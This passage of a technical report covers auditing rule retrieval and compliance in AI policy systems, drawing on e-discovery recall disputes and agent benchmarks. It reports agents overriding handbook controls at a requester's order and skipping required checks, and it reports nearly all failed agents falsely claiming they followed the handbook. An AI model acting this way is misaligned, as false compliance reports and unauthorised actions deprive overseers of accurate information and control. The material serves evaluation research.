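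Anytime-valid methods account for repeated looks at the data but not for changing traffic. A long run of successes in spring can push the score past 20 in summer, after recall has already fallen. The operator should restart the score after every significant change to the rules or the selector, and at regular intervals even if nothing seems to have changed.

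## Disputes over scope, independence and the required level

For more than a decade, litigants have disputed which stages of a system an audit should cover, who should carry it out, and how much recall is enough. These questions can't be answered with statistics, and an operator who audits rule retrieval has to answer them too.

### One stage or the whole process

Lawyers often use search terms to narrow a collection before they apply technology-assisted review (TAR). If the search terms keep 50% of the responsive documents and the review finds 70% of those, the whole process has found only 35% of the responsive documents in the original collection. This share is called end-to-end recall. A producing party that validates only the review can still report 70% recall.

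Multiplying the stages' recall rates is guaranteed to give the exact overall recall only if the auditor measures each stage on the documents the previous stage passed on. If the auditor tests each stage on the full collection, overall recall also depends on how many of the same documents the stages miss. Two stages that each miss 10% of the relevant documents could together miss as little as 10% or as much as 20%.

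Courts have often allowed parties to apply search terms before TAR. The Sedona Conference's *TAR Case Law Primer, Second Edition* (2023), a survey by a legal research institute, covers rulings up to the end of 2022. In a 2013 case about hip implants, the manufacturer Biomet used search terms to cut 19.5 million documents and attachments to 3.9 million before applying TAR. The plaintiffs wanted Biomet to start again and apply TAR to the whole collection. The judge refused because starting again would cost Biomet at least a million dollars and the likely benefit didn't justify the expense. In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), the court allowed search terms first because the parties had agreed to them, but remarked that they should not be used before TAR "in a perfect world".

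These two rulings rest on cost and on an agreement, and neither sets a minimum share of responsive documents that search terms must keep. The Sedona Conference says courts increasingly allow search terms to be applied before TAR, though one court preferred TAR first in 2017 and another denied in 2022 that any general principle permits search terms first. A court that allows search terms can still require a check on them. In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt* (2018), the judge ordered a random sample of the documents that the search terms had excluded, and saw no reason to reserve such samples for TAR.

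The fullest argument against validating only one stage comes from an antitrust case about diisocyanates, chemicals used to make polyurethane. The defendants had collected more than ten million documents. They planned to apply search terms, run TAR on the remaining documents, and stop when estimated recall within that remainder reached 70%. As the court's special master, Francis (2021) advised in *Report and Recommendation* that measuring recall for TAR alone would be "plainly unreasonable" unless the parties had agreed to it.

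An example from Maura Grossman, the plaintiffs' expert, shows why. A party collects a million documents, of which 100,000 are responsive. Search terms discard 600,000 documents, including 30,000 responsive ones. TAR then finds 49,000 of the remaining 70,000. The party would report 70% recall, although it found only 49% of all the responsive documents. Of the 51,000 it missed, 30,000 would be among the documents discarded by the search terms, which nobody sampled, and 21,000 among those TAR rejected, which were sampled.

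The two sides also disagreed about the search terms. The plaintiffs' terms matched between 67% and 87% of each defendant's documents, and the defendants' own terms matched between 29% and 55%. The defendants objected to the volume, but they had not systematically tested whether their narrower terms missed responsive documents, having tried them only on documents already produced to the Justice Department. Francis pointed out that results from documents already selected as responsive don't carry over to the whole collection. An operator makes the same mistake by testing a topic router on rules the system has already retrieved.

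Francis also thought that a high match rate matters less when a ranking model comes next, because the model pushes irrelevant documents to the bottom, where nobody reads them. The first stage should therefore favour recall over precision. The advice is sensible for rule retrieval too, as long as later stages can handle the extra candidates.

The issue returned in 2026 in an antitrust case against the healthcare company Zelis and several large insurers over the repricing of medical claims. According to the *Joint Progress Report* (2026), the parties had disagreed about whether TAR 1.0 (an older form of TAR that stops learning before the main review) was acceptable, how to validate search terms and how to validate TAR. In July they agreed on a protocol that settled all three points. It requires recall of at least 70%, but only on documents subject to TAR, which the parties may limit to those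 that match the search terms. If the search terms matched half of the responsive documents, a review that found only 35% of all responsive documents would pass.

The protocol lets the parties reopen the search terms if the terms turn out to miss responsive material. But the recall sample can't reveal what the terms missed, because it contains none of the documents they excluded.

By August the parties were disputing the search terms themselves. In the *Joint Status Report and Proposed Agenda* (2026), the defendants complained that the plaintiffs had responded to their individual lists with 74 search strings for all defendants to use. One string would match any document containing a word such as "email" or "talk", and an earlier set of terms had matched more than 95% of some defendants' collections. The plaintiffs replied that the defendants' own lists were nearly identical and that the parties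 could negotiate overbroad terms later. They also said the defendants' lawyers had told them that every defendant would use TAR. If so, Francis's argument applies, and the match rate alone is a weak objection.

### The stages of a policy system

A policy system can lose a rule during extraction, routing, ranking or filtering. In the earlier example with a reranker, the hypothetical operator's search missed 50 applicable pairs, and the reranker rejected another 150. Suppose a topic router caused 30 of the 50 search misses, and extraction had already lost rules that would have produced 105 more applicable pairs.

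| Stage | Applicable pairs before | Applicable pairs after | Recall of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 2,105 | 2,000 | 95.0% |
| Routing | 2,000 | 1,970 | 98.5% |
| Ranking | 1,970 | 1,950 | 99.0% |
| Filtering | 1,950 | 1,800 | 92.3% |
| Whole process | 2,105 | 1,800 | 85.5% |

The supplier of the ranking model could truthfully advertise 99% recall, and the operator could report 90% for the stored rules just as truthfully. A customer who wants to know how much of the original policy reaches the model needs the 85.5% figure.

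The operator should count extraction losses in rule-situation pairs, because the share of missing rules can be misleading. If a single omitted rule out of 1,501 applies in 200 of the 500 situations, it doubles the number of misses and lowers recall from 90% to 82%.

Certifying each stage separately and multiplying the bounds weakens the guarantee. If each of four bounds has a 5% chance of being false, the product is guaranteed with only 80% confidence. An end-to-end audit needs only one bound. Labellers take random situations, work out from the original policy which rules apply, and check which of those rules reached the final prompt. This is slow, but it catches rules that were never in the store. The counts for each stage still help show what to repair.

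### Who draws the sample and sees the misses

The diisocyanates plaintiffs proposed a validation sample of 5,000 documents. It would contain 500 that the review had found, 1,500 that reviewers had rejected, 1,500 that TAR had ranked too low to review, and 1,500 that the search terms had excluded. An expert would label all of them in a blind review.

Francis recommended that the court deny both sides' motions. The defendants' validation was inadequate, but the plaintiffs could not impose their own method while reasonable alternatives existed. Francis considered the plaintiffs' plan too demanding because it measured reviewers' mistakes, something courts had generally not required. A court could allow for those mistakes by raising the acceptable recall from 70% to perhaps 72% or 75%.

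That allowance looks too small. In Forrest's example of five million documents, ignoring the rejected group would inflate recall by ten percentage points even if only 5% of that group were responsive. The argument is weaker still for rule retrieval, because when a reranker wrongly rejects a rule, that is the selector's own error.

The court let the defendants use their own search terms, provided that they validated the terms and TAR together. According to Sidley, they also had to identify the relevant documents in the last two batches they reviewed, state how many they had withheld as privileged, and provide their recall calculations. The plaintiffs could then challenge the result. The defendants acknowledged a "powerful incentive" to avoid terms that were too narrow, since they would bear the risk of a failed search. That incentive depends on validation that can expose a failed search, and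 it weakens if the party running the search can also influence the labels.

Guha, Henderson and Zambrano (2022), in *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech*, examine how discretion over a process can distort its reported performance, through abuse or mistakes. The party that runs TAR chooses the training documents, the stopping point and the validation method, all of which can affect the result. An overall figure can also hide poor performance on one kind of document. They conclude that abuse is possible but preventable with the right review processes, and recommend better metrics.

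When misses are rare, a little discretion matters a great deal. If the hypothetical operator samples 2,400 excluded pairs, there is a 52% chance that the sample contains no misses. An operator who could quietly discard a sample with misses and draw again would have an 89% chance of getting one without misses within three attempts. An operator whose sample contains one doubtful miss could relabel it "not applicable" and raise certified recall from 55% to 66%. Neither choice requires much dishonesty, since people can usually find a reason to doubt an inconvenient sample or label.

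Producing parties have reasonable arguments for keeping control:

- Cost: the diisocyanates defendants argued that broader search terms would raise storage costs and make TAR harder to train, because a smaller share of the documents would be responsive. Francis accepted both points but found that the defendants had not estimated the costs reliably.
- Confidentiality: sampling excluded documents may mean showing an opponent material that has nothing to do with the case. Guha and colleagues report complaints from defence lawyers that opponents use demands for transparency to raise costs and extract confidential information.
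- Knowledge of the data: the Zelis defendants argued that each company understood its own documents and used different software, so a single list of search terms would not suit everyone.

An operator can make similar arguments. Labelling every rule in 59 situations takes about 246 hours, customer conversations are private, and publishing fraud rules could help fraudsters. The bank's staff may also be the only people who know what counts as a "recent" alert. These are good reasons to keep the logs confidential and let the operator's experts help write the labelling standard, but they don't justify letting the operator choose the sample or be the only one to see which rules the system missed.

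A reasonable compromise is for the operator to freeze the selector and the log before an outside auditor draws the sample. The operator's experts can then label the sample blind. The auditor relabels some of the pairs under a confidentiality agreement, including pairs that the experts called inapplicable. Including those pairs fills a gap in the Zelis protocol. Under that protocol, the other side receives the responsive documents from the groups that reviewers rejected or never read, but not the documents that the expert labelled non-responsive, so it can't check whether the expert rejected too many.

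Outside access can also be a remedy for secrecy. In a 2020 case about contaminated blood pressure drugs, the defendants started using TAR without telling the plaintiffs. Sidley reports that the court held them to a protocol the parties had negotiated but never signed, including two terms the defendants had rejected. The protocol let the plaintiffs examine 5,000 documents that the defendants had classed as non-responsive. In an earlier case, a court required the requesting party to pay half the cost of quality checks if it insisted on them. A regulator could split the cost of an audit similarly, but an operator that pays the whole bill should not be able to choose a new auditor after a bad result.

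### How much recall is enough

In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a lawsuit by authors over the use of their books, the parties disagreed about whether to validate searches by recall or elusion. For the precision of the sample, the plaintiffs proposed "98% +/-2%" and OpenAI proposed "95% +/-5%".

If the first number in each pair is the confidence level and the second is the margin of error, the plaintiffs' version requires a sample of about 3,382 documents and OpenAI's requires 385. Neither version sets a minimum recall, and the margins of error don't apply to recall. If 1% of documents were responsive, the plaintiffs' sample would contain about 34 responsive documents and OpenAI's about four, too few for either sample to measure recall precisely.

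The magistrate judge imposed neither proposal. According to Sidley, the ruling required each party to disclose its validation method, how it chose its confidence measure, and its end-to-end recall. A producing party had to reveal its search terms, but the other side had no say in choosing them, because the judge feared repeated delays and disputes. The ruling is helpful on scope and disclosure but doesn't specify what recall is high enough.

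Other cases give some idea of what courts and parties have accepted:

| Case | Recall | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Domestic Airline Travel* (2018) | 97.4%, with 16.7% precision | The court gave the plaintiffs more time to deal with the irrelevant documents |
| *Lawson v. Spirit AeroSystems* (2020) | About 85% | The court refused to order more review |
| *Diisocyanates* (2022) | 74% to 89% for search terms and TAR together | Francis found the recall reasonable but told some defendants to review more |
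| *Zelis* (2026) | At least 70% for TAR alone | The parties agreed that a review reaching this level is presumptively valid |

Many parties and judges treat 70% to 80% recall as reasonable, but the figures aren't directly comparable. Only some count relevant documents that the search terms missed, and the Diisocyanates validation did not recheck documents that reviewers had already rejected. A 75% estimate that counts documents missed by search terms and reviewers may reflect a better search than an 85% estimate that leaves them out.

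The legal standard behind these numbers requires a reasonable search, not a perfect one, and courts judge reasonableness partly by proportionality. Under the federal rules, a judge weighs the search's burden against its likely benefit, considering the importance of the issues, the money at stake, the parties' resources, who has access to the information, and how much the evidence would help resolve the case.

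In *Lawson*, for example, the first review reached 68.5% recall, and the plaintiff demanded between 75% and 85%. The defendant agreed to 80% and reached about 85%. The plaintiff then asked the defendant to review another 1,850 potentially responsive documents. By then the review had cost $600,000, or about $66 for each responsive document produced, and only 3.3% of 322,000 documents were responsive. The court refused the request, and a later ruling made the plaintiff pay the defendant's TAR costs.

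Proportionality can also support more checking. In *City of Rockford*, a case about drug prices, the judge found that the stakes were enormous and that the defendants had given no evidence that a random sample would be expensive. Biomet, by contrast, would have had to spend a million dollars or more to repeat its search. Sampling to check whether a search failed usually costs much less than a new search, so a decision not to require a new search is a poor precedent for refusing a sample.

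Courts also consider more than recall. In 2022 Francis wrote that recall alone is weak evidence of whether a party has searched properly for rare documents. Relevant documents made up 19% and 15% of the last batches some defendants had reviewed, so Francis told them to continue at least until the share fell to 10% and the new documents had little value.

*Domestic Airline Travel* shows the risk of raising recall without regard to precision. The defendant first reported 85% recall and 58% precision, but the plaintiffs calculated from its validation sample that precision was only 16.7%. The defendant had produced millions of irrelevant documents, and 70 lawyers could not read everything by the deadline. An operator who retrieves hundreds of extra rules to reach a recall target may similarly overload the model.

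### Common standards and the audit report

No single standard has emerged, and an end-to-end standard would have to combine the Zelis protocol with the 2023 model protocol from The Future Society and IEEE. The Zelis protocol uses a smaller version of the three-part blind sample from *Broiler Chicken*, with 400 documents found by the review, 400 rejected by reviewers and 1,200 that nobody reviewed. It states that a recall estimate doesn't settle whether a review is complete, because the importance of the missed documents matters too. The model protocol has a larger sample of excluded documents, which makes it more useful for checking the search-term stage.

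Generative AI makes parts of these protocols obsolete. The Zelis protocol defines TAR as supervised learning from human reviewers' decisions, and a tool such as aiR, which works from written instructions, doesn't clearly fit that definition. The protocol's stopping rule for continuous learning is based on the share of responsive documents in the last few batches, so it doesn't clearly apply to a tool that labels the entire collection in one pass. The validation sample still works because it tests what the process found and missed, whatever method was used. A standard for policy audits should therefore specify the sample and the disclosures and let the operator choose the selector.

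An operator's audit report would need at least the following:

| What to disclose | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The policy version, the stages covered and the losses at each stage | A high recall for one stage may be a low recall overall |
| The versions of the store, selector and prompt, and the dates of the logged situations | Readers can tell whether the certificate still describes the current system |
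| Who drew the sample, the size and sampling rate of each group, and any earlier samples | Repeated draws increase the chance of passing by luck |
| The labelling standard, who applied it, whether they were blind, and how often a second labeller agreed on applicable pairs | Different labellers can produce very different recall figures |
| The raw counts, the estimate, and the lower bound with its confidence level | Readers can recalculate the result and see how much depends on a few labels |
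| The complete-retrieval rate and separate results for critical rules | Overall recall says little about either |
| Every miss in the sample, or a confidential list that an independent person has examined | A count doesn't show how serious the misses were |
| The target, who set it and when | An operator who sets the target after seeing the result can always meet it |

The report should also explain any situations or rules the operator left out before sampling. For example, an operator might exclude conversations in languages its labellers can't read. That may be unavoidable, but the certificate then covers only the remaining conversations.

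### Why a critical rule may need a higher level

A recall of 70% or 80% can be reasonable in a lawsuit partly because documents often overlap. If a search misses one email about a meeting, it may find a reply, a calendar entry or another copy, and lawyers can question the people who attended. But a missed rule may have no substitute in the prompt. If the agent doesn't receive the rule that it must cancel a card, it probably can't infer that step from the other three rules that apply to the conversation.

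At these levels, a system would also usually miss at least one applicable rule. If four rules apply and misses are independent, it would retrieve all four 41% of the time at 80% recall and 24% of the time at 70%.

For a critical rule, the expected number of misses is a better starting point for setting the required recall than a customary percentage. If a fraud rule applies in 1,000 conversations a year, 70% recall means 300 misses a year. Averaging one miss a year requires 99.9% recall. Certifying 99.9% at 95% confidence would take 2,995 applicable conversations without a miss, or about three years of traffic.

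Each extra document in a lawsuit may take a lawyer's time, whereas an extra rule adds a few hundred tokens to a prompt. Suppose loading the fraud rule costs one cent, including any harm from a longer prompt, and missing it when it applies costs $500 on average. If the model always follows the rule when it is loaded, loading it is worthwhile whenever its chance of applying is above one in 50,000. A rule about greetings might cost only ten cents to miss. If it also costs one cent to load, it should load only when its chance of applying is above one in ten.

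This calculation suggests that the operator should not rely on the selector to include the fraud rule. The operator can put the rule in the core that every prompt includes or, if every relevant case passes through the tool that freezes and cancels cards, link the rule to that tool. A program can then confirm that the rule was present each time, which is far easier than certifying 99.9% recall from a sample. The core has to stay small, so the operator still needs a selector for most rules, and a recall target of 80% or 90% may be adequate for rules where a miss does little harm.

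## Whether a surfaced rule is followed

Recall predicts compliance only loosely. A model can make the right decision even when the selector missed the rule, and it can break a rule in its prompt. An operator who wants to know whether the system follows its policy therefore has to measure both recall and compliance.

### Good decisions without the governing rule

*When Retrieval Metrics Mislead* (Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) tests whether low recall leads to worse decisions. It uses 280 moments when an agent was about to act in simulated airline conversations from τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 195 of these moments to decide whether to allow the action, require more checks or refuse it. They tested it on the other 85, which came from 15 tasks not used in training.

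Each training input included the governing rule, the one statement that decides the case according to the benchmark. In the test, the researchers changed only that line. A selector chose the replacement from 122 statements by comparing embeddings, and it ranked the governing rule first for only 6 of the 85 states (7%). The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three decisions.

| Text supplied | Score | Difference from the governing rule (95% interval) |
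|---|---|---|
| Governing rule | 0.604 | |
| Top retrieved statement | 0.580 | −0.024 (−0.233 to +0.207) |
| Random other statement | 0.315 | −0.288 (−0.543 to −0.017) |
| No statement | 0.206 | −0.398 (−0.647 to −0.096) |

Exact-match recall counts a retrieval as a success only if it returns the designated statement. The retrieved text scored 0.58, compared with the roughly 0.34 expected if every other statement were no more useful than a random one. Exact-match recall therefore greatly understated how useful the text was to this classifier.

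An annotator judged that 10 of the 79 non-matching statements retrieved were sufficient for the decision and another 10 were partly relevant. Counting the sufficient ones as successes would raise recall from 7% to 19%. The other 59 didn't apply as rules, and many were facts about a booking. They resembled the customer's request much more closely than random statements did, so the classifier may have used them as clues. They were also about twice as long as the random statements, and the experiment didn't separate the effect of length from that of resemblance.

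Labelling every applicable rule, instead of only one, would fix only part of this problem. Most of the retrieved text clearly did not apply, yet the classifier still did well with it.

The result doesn't show that retrieved text is as good as the governing rule. The interval runs from a loss of 23 points to a gain of 21. The researchers had decided beforehand to tolerate a loss of up to 5 points, so the whole interval would have to lie above −5 points. If the interval narrows with the square root of the number of tasks and the estimated difference stays the same, this would take about 970 test tasks, and the airline benchmark has 50.

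The small difference also depended on how the researchers trained the classifier. Retrieved text lowered scores by up to 16 points with under-trained versions and by 15 points with the most heavily trained one. A larger version, Qwen2.5-7B, scored only 0.47 with the governing rule and 0.53 with text from a second selector, although that difference could be due to chance. When classifiers make so many mistakes with the right rule, their scores have less room to fall with the wrong one, so the score of a model that follows rules closely might fall much more.

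### Agents that break rules they have found

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of the opposite failure. This benchmark from Surge AI has 65 office tasks in finance, human resources, insurance, logistics and medical billing, set at ten fictional companies. Experts wrote handbooks of 20 to 124 pages, and each task uses a different version, with changed thresholds or approvers, so a model can't rely on memory. The request is short, such as dealing with the day's unread emails according to the handbook. The agent has to open the handbook, find the relevant clauses and apply them over about 30 tool calls.

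Programs check 824 criteria, an average of about 13 per task. Of these, 592 test whether the agent did what the handbook required and 232 test whether it avoided what the handbook prohibited. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion for its task, and each model attempts each task four times. When Surge AI released the benchmark in June 2026, no model passed more than 25% of attempts. Claude Fable 5 later reached 36.2%, the best result in the paper. Claude Opus 5.5 now leads the leaderboard on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page with 52.3%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 47.7% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 47.1%.

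Agents can follow most of the rules and still have a low pass rate, because a pass requires meeting every criterion. If the criteria were independent and equally hard, a pass rate of 36.2% would correspond to meeting about 92% of them, and 52.3% to about 95%. Allowing one failed criterion raised Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate from 21.9% to about 46%. However, Panavas and colleagues found that the failed criterion was often an important control, such as an approval or a hold.

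They describe four patterns of failure:

| Pattern | Example | Failure to find or to apply the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| A request overrides the handbook | GPT-5.5 processed a dismissal on a vice-president's order, although the handbook required written authorisation from one of two other people | To apply: in one attempt it looked for the authorisation, found none and went ahead |
| The agent makes a check but acts against the result | Claude Opus 4.8 looked up who had approved a $7,500 expense, then mistook the analyst who had spent the money for the finance controller | To apply |
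| The agent skips a check | Gemini 3.5 Flash sent an insurer a request that relied on a lab result one day too old, without opening the result | Unclear: the agent may have overlooked the time limit or ignored it |
| The agent wrongly reports compliance | Nearly every failed attempt ended with a claim to have followed the handbook | Neither: the error is in the report |

The paper doesn't count the failures of each kind. Agents in failed attempts found the handbook, quoted from it and cited sections, which suggests that most failures were in applying the rules. But an agent can cite a section without reading the clause that decides the case. Panavas and colleagues also mention missed reads when explaining why extra reasoning sometimes doesn't help, so at least some failures probably came from not finding a rule. To distinguish failures to find a rule from failures to apply it, an evaluator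 would need a log of the text the agent opened before each action.

### Skipped checks with correct outcomes

Many agent tests compare the final state of a database with the expected one. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) shows that these tests can miss cases where the agent skips a check the policy requires. Suppose an airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and a customer asks to cancel a flight they say they booked this morning. The agent should look up the booking time. If it takes the customer's word instead and the customer is honest, the cancellation is correct and the test records a success.

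The IBM researchers built on Zwerdling and colleagues' system, which turns policy passages into code. For each action that changed a booking, they ran the code that checks whether the policy allows it. Whenever the check required a fact, a program searched the agent's earlier tool calls for a lookup that would have supplied it. If there was none, the agent had acted without the required information, and the researchers counted a near-miss if the final outcome was still correct.

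Six models each attempted 50 airline tasks four times. Near-misses, in which the agent reached the correct result but skipped a check, occurred in 8% to 17% of the runs in which the agent changed something. Those runs include failures, so the percentages understate the share of correct results that involved a skipped check. Qwen2.5-72b, for example, finished about 78 of its 200 runs correctly, and about 12 of those (15%) were near-misses. Agents most often failed to check whether a new flight was available before moving a customer onto it.

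The rates depend on which program searches for lookups. One researcher labelled about 400 runs by hand, and the program the researchers chose matched every label. Another program, written by a different model, was much less accurate, and only 35% to 41% of the near-misses it reported were real. The researchers used the same 400 runs to choose their program, so it may be less accurate on other agents.

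τ-bench normally puts the whole policy in the prompt, so these near-misses are probably failures to apply a rule that the agent had. A retrieval miss could be hidden in the same way. If the selector had left out the 24-hour rule, an agent that cancelled for an honest customer would still have passed. An operator can expose both problems by adding cases in which the customer is wrong about the booking time, or by checking whether the agent looked it up.

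### The cost of retrieving too much

Raising k improves recall but also adds rules that don't apply. *Agentic-ZTA* (2026) tested a selector on only seven queries, each with one correct rule. Returning three rules included the correct one every time, so returning all seven couldn't improve recall, and it reduced precision to 14%.

The hypothetical operator loads 20 rules per situation, of which about 16 don't apply. When Eliav gave models 20 rules that all applied at once, Gemini 3.5 Flash followed every rule in 83% of its essays, Claude Sonnet 5 in 75% and the weakest model in 35%. Following the four or so that apply should be easier, but the operator's model also has to recognise that the others don't apply, which Eliav's test didn't measure.

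Kutomanov (2026), in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, measured that kind of error. The models copied a meaningless text while replacing certain words according to a list of rules. A model "misfires" when it applies a rule to a word that no rule covers. An analysis of earlier results from GPT-4o mini found that misfires were common. Even with a single rule, the model misfired more than 20 times as often as it missed a required replacement. In 66% of the answers with misfires, it had made every required replacement, so a test that scored only the applicable rules would have given those answers full marks.

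That analysis covered only the 38% of answers that kept the original line structure, and the model is old. Swapping words is also very different from deciding whether a refund rule applies. Still, an operator should count how often the agent applies a rule it shouldn't, because ordinary compliance scores don't count these errors.

Whether a model follows the rules depends on their complexity as well as their number. Liu and colleagues generated policies with nested if/else conditions, varying the nesting depth and the number of tasks per policy. As the depth rose from one to three, Qwen-3-32B's success rate fell from 83% to 68% with three tasks, and from 71% to 11% with twelve. Current models are much stronger but still make mistakes with conditional instructions. On ComplexConstraints, a Surge AI benchmark in which some constraints apply only under certain conditions, GPT-6 Astra has the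 best score, 70.8%.

Models can also stop following a rule as a conversation gets longer. Kutomanov cites an experiment in which Mistral Large 3 followed 73% of its prohibitions at the fifth turn and 33% at the sixteenth, but still carried out every mandatory action. Repeating the rules may help. In a 2024 test that Kutomanov reviews, repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share that models met by an average of 22 percentage points. An operator could therefore repeat a critical rule in the prompt just before the action it governs.

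### An experiment that separates the losses

An operator can find out where compliance is lost by running the same agent on the same situations under four conditions:

- no rules
- the rules that the selector retrieved
- the reference set, which contains exactly the rules that labellers judged applicable
- all 1,500 rules

Everything else has to stay the same, including the tools, the account records and the conversation so far. The agent should work in a copy of the bank's systems so that the test doesn't cancel real cards. The operator should run each situation several times, because a model's actions vary, and shuffle the rules, because their order can affect which ones the model follows.

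The main score is the share of applicable pairs in which the agent did what the rule requires, including any check it calls for. Suppose the hypothetical operator scores 40% with no rules, 85% with the retrieved rules, 94% with the reference set and 70% with all the rules.

| Comparison | Difference | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reference set minus no rules | 54 points | How much the right rules improve the agent's behaviour |
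| Reference set minus retrieved rules | 9 points | The total cost of imperfect retrieval |
| Retrieved rules minus all rules | 15 points | The benefit of selecting rules instead of loading everything |
| 100% minus reference set | 6 points | Failures that remain when the agent has exactly the right rules |

Retrieval lowers the score by nine points, both by missing rules and by adding inapplicable ones. A fifth condition can separate these effects by giving the agent only the retrieved rules that apply. If the agent then scores 88.6%, missing rules account for 5.4 points of the loss and inapplicable rules for 3.6. Raising k would probably reduce the loss from missing rules and increase the loss from inapplicable ones.

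A useful additional test replaces the retrieved rules with random inapplicable ones of about the same number and length. In Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein's experiment, the classifier scored 11 points higher with a random statement than with no statement. Its training inputs had always included a statement, so leaving it out may have lowered the score partly because the input was unfamiliar. Comparing retrieved rules with random ones, rather than with none, reduces this problem.

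The studies covered so far each ran only some of these conditions. Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein didn't try loading all the statements. Sun and colleagues found that loading every rule could do worse than selecting rules, but without a reference set they couldn't measure how much a perfect selector would gain. Shi and colleagues' banking test had no condition without documents. In that test, GPT-5.2's success rate was 25% with retrieval and 33% with exactly the required documents, which suggests that better retrieval could have raised it by only about eight points.

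Labelling takes the most effort, at about 246 hours for 59 situations, while the extra runs mostly use computing time. If the reference and retrieved conditions give different results on 13% of pairs, the nine-point gap would have a margin of error of about 4.5 points at 95% confidence. The margin would be about nine points if all four pairs in a situation always changed together.

Any disagreement about which rules apply also affects the reference set. If labellers overlook an applicable rule, the agent doesn't receive it in the reference condition and the score doesn't count it, so the experiment can't reveal the resulting error. The condition with no rules may also be impossible to run fairly if some tools appear only in the documents, as in Shi and colleagues' test.

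### Reporting recall and compliance together

The operator should publish the counts for retrieval and compliance in one table. In the example, the agent follows 90% of the applicable rules it receives and happens to comply with 40% of those it doesn't:

| | Complied | Did not comply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | 1,620 | 180 | 1,800 |
| Missed | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 1,700 | 300 | 2,000 |

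The rule was in the prompt in 60% of the violations. This can't be worked out from recall (90%) and overall compliance (85%) alone. If the selector found the other 200 rules without adding unnecessary ones, and the agent followed 90% of them, compliance would rise to 90%. If retrieval stayed the same but the agent followed 95% of the retrieved rules instead of 90%, compliance would rise to 89.5%. The agent complied without the rule in 80 cases, but a small change in the facts could turn these into violations.

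*ScenarioBench* (2025) is a useful model for this kind of report. For each synthetic scenario, it specifies the correct decision and the clauses that govern it, including exceptions. It scores decisions, retrieval and the agent's explanation separately, and requires the explanation to cite only clauses the system retrieved. This catches an agent that cites a rule it never received, but an agent can still cite a retrieved rule without having used it.

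The operator cannot rely on the agent's own account to judge compliance, given the false reports in HANDBOOK.md. Model judges can also greatly overestimate compliance. In an experiment Kutomanov describes, with ten simultaneous instructions, a judge model rated 66% of answers fully compliant, while a program rated 21% fully compliant. Programs should therefore check whatever they can, such as whether the agent looked up the booking time before cancelling. People can then check a random sample of the rest without knowing which rules the agent received.
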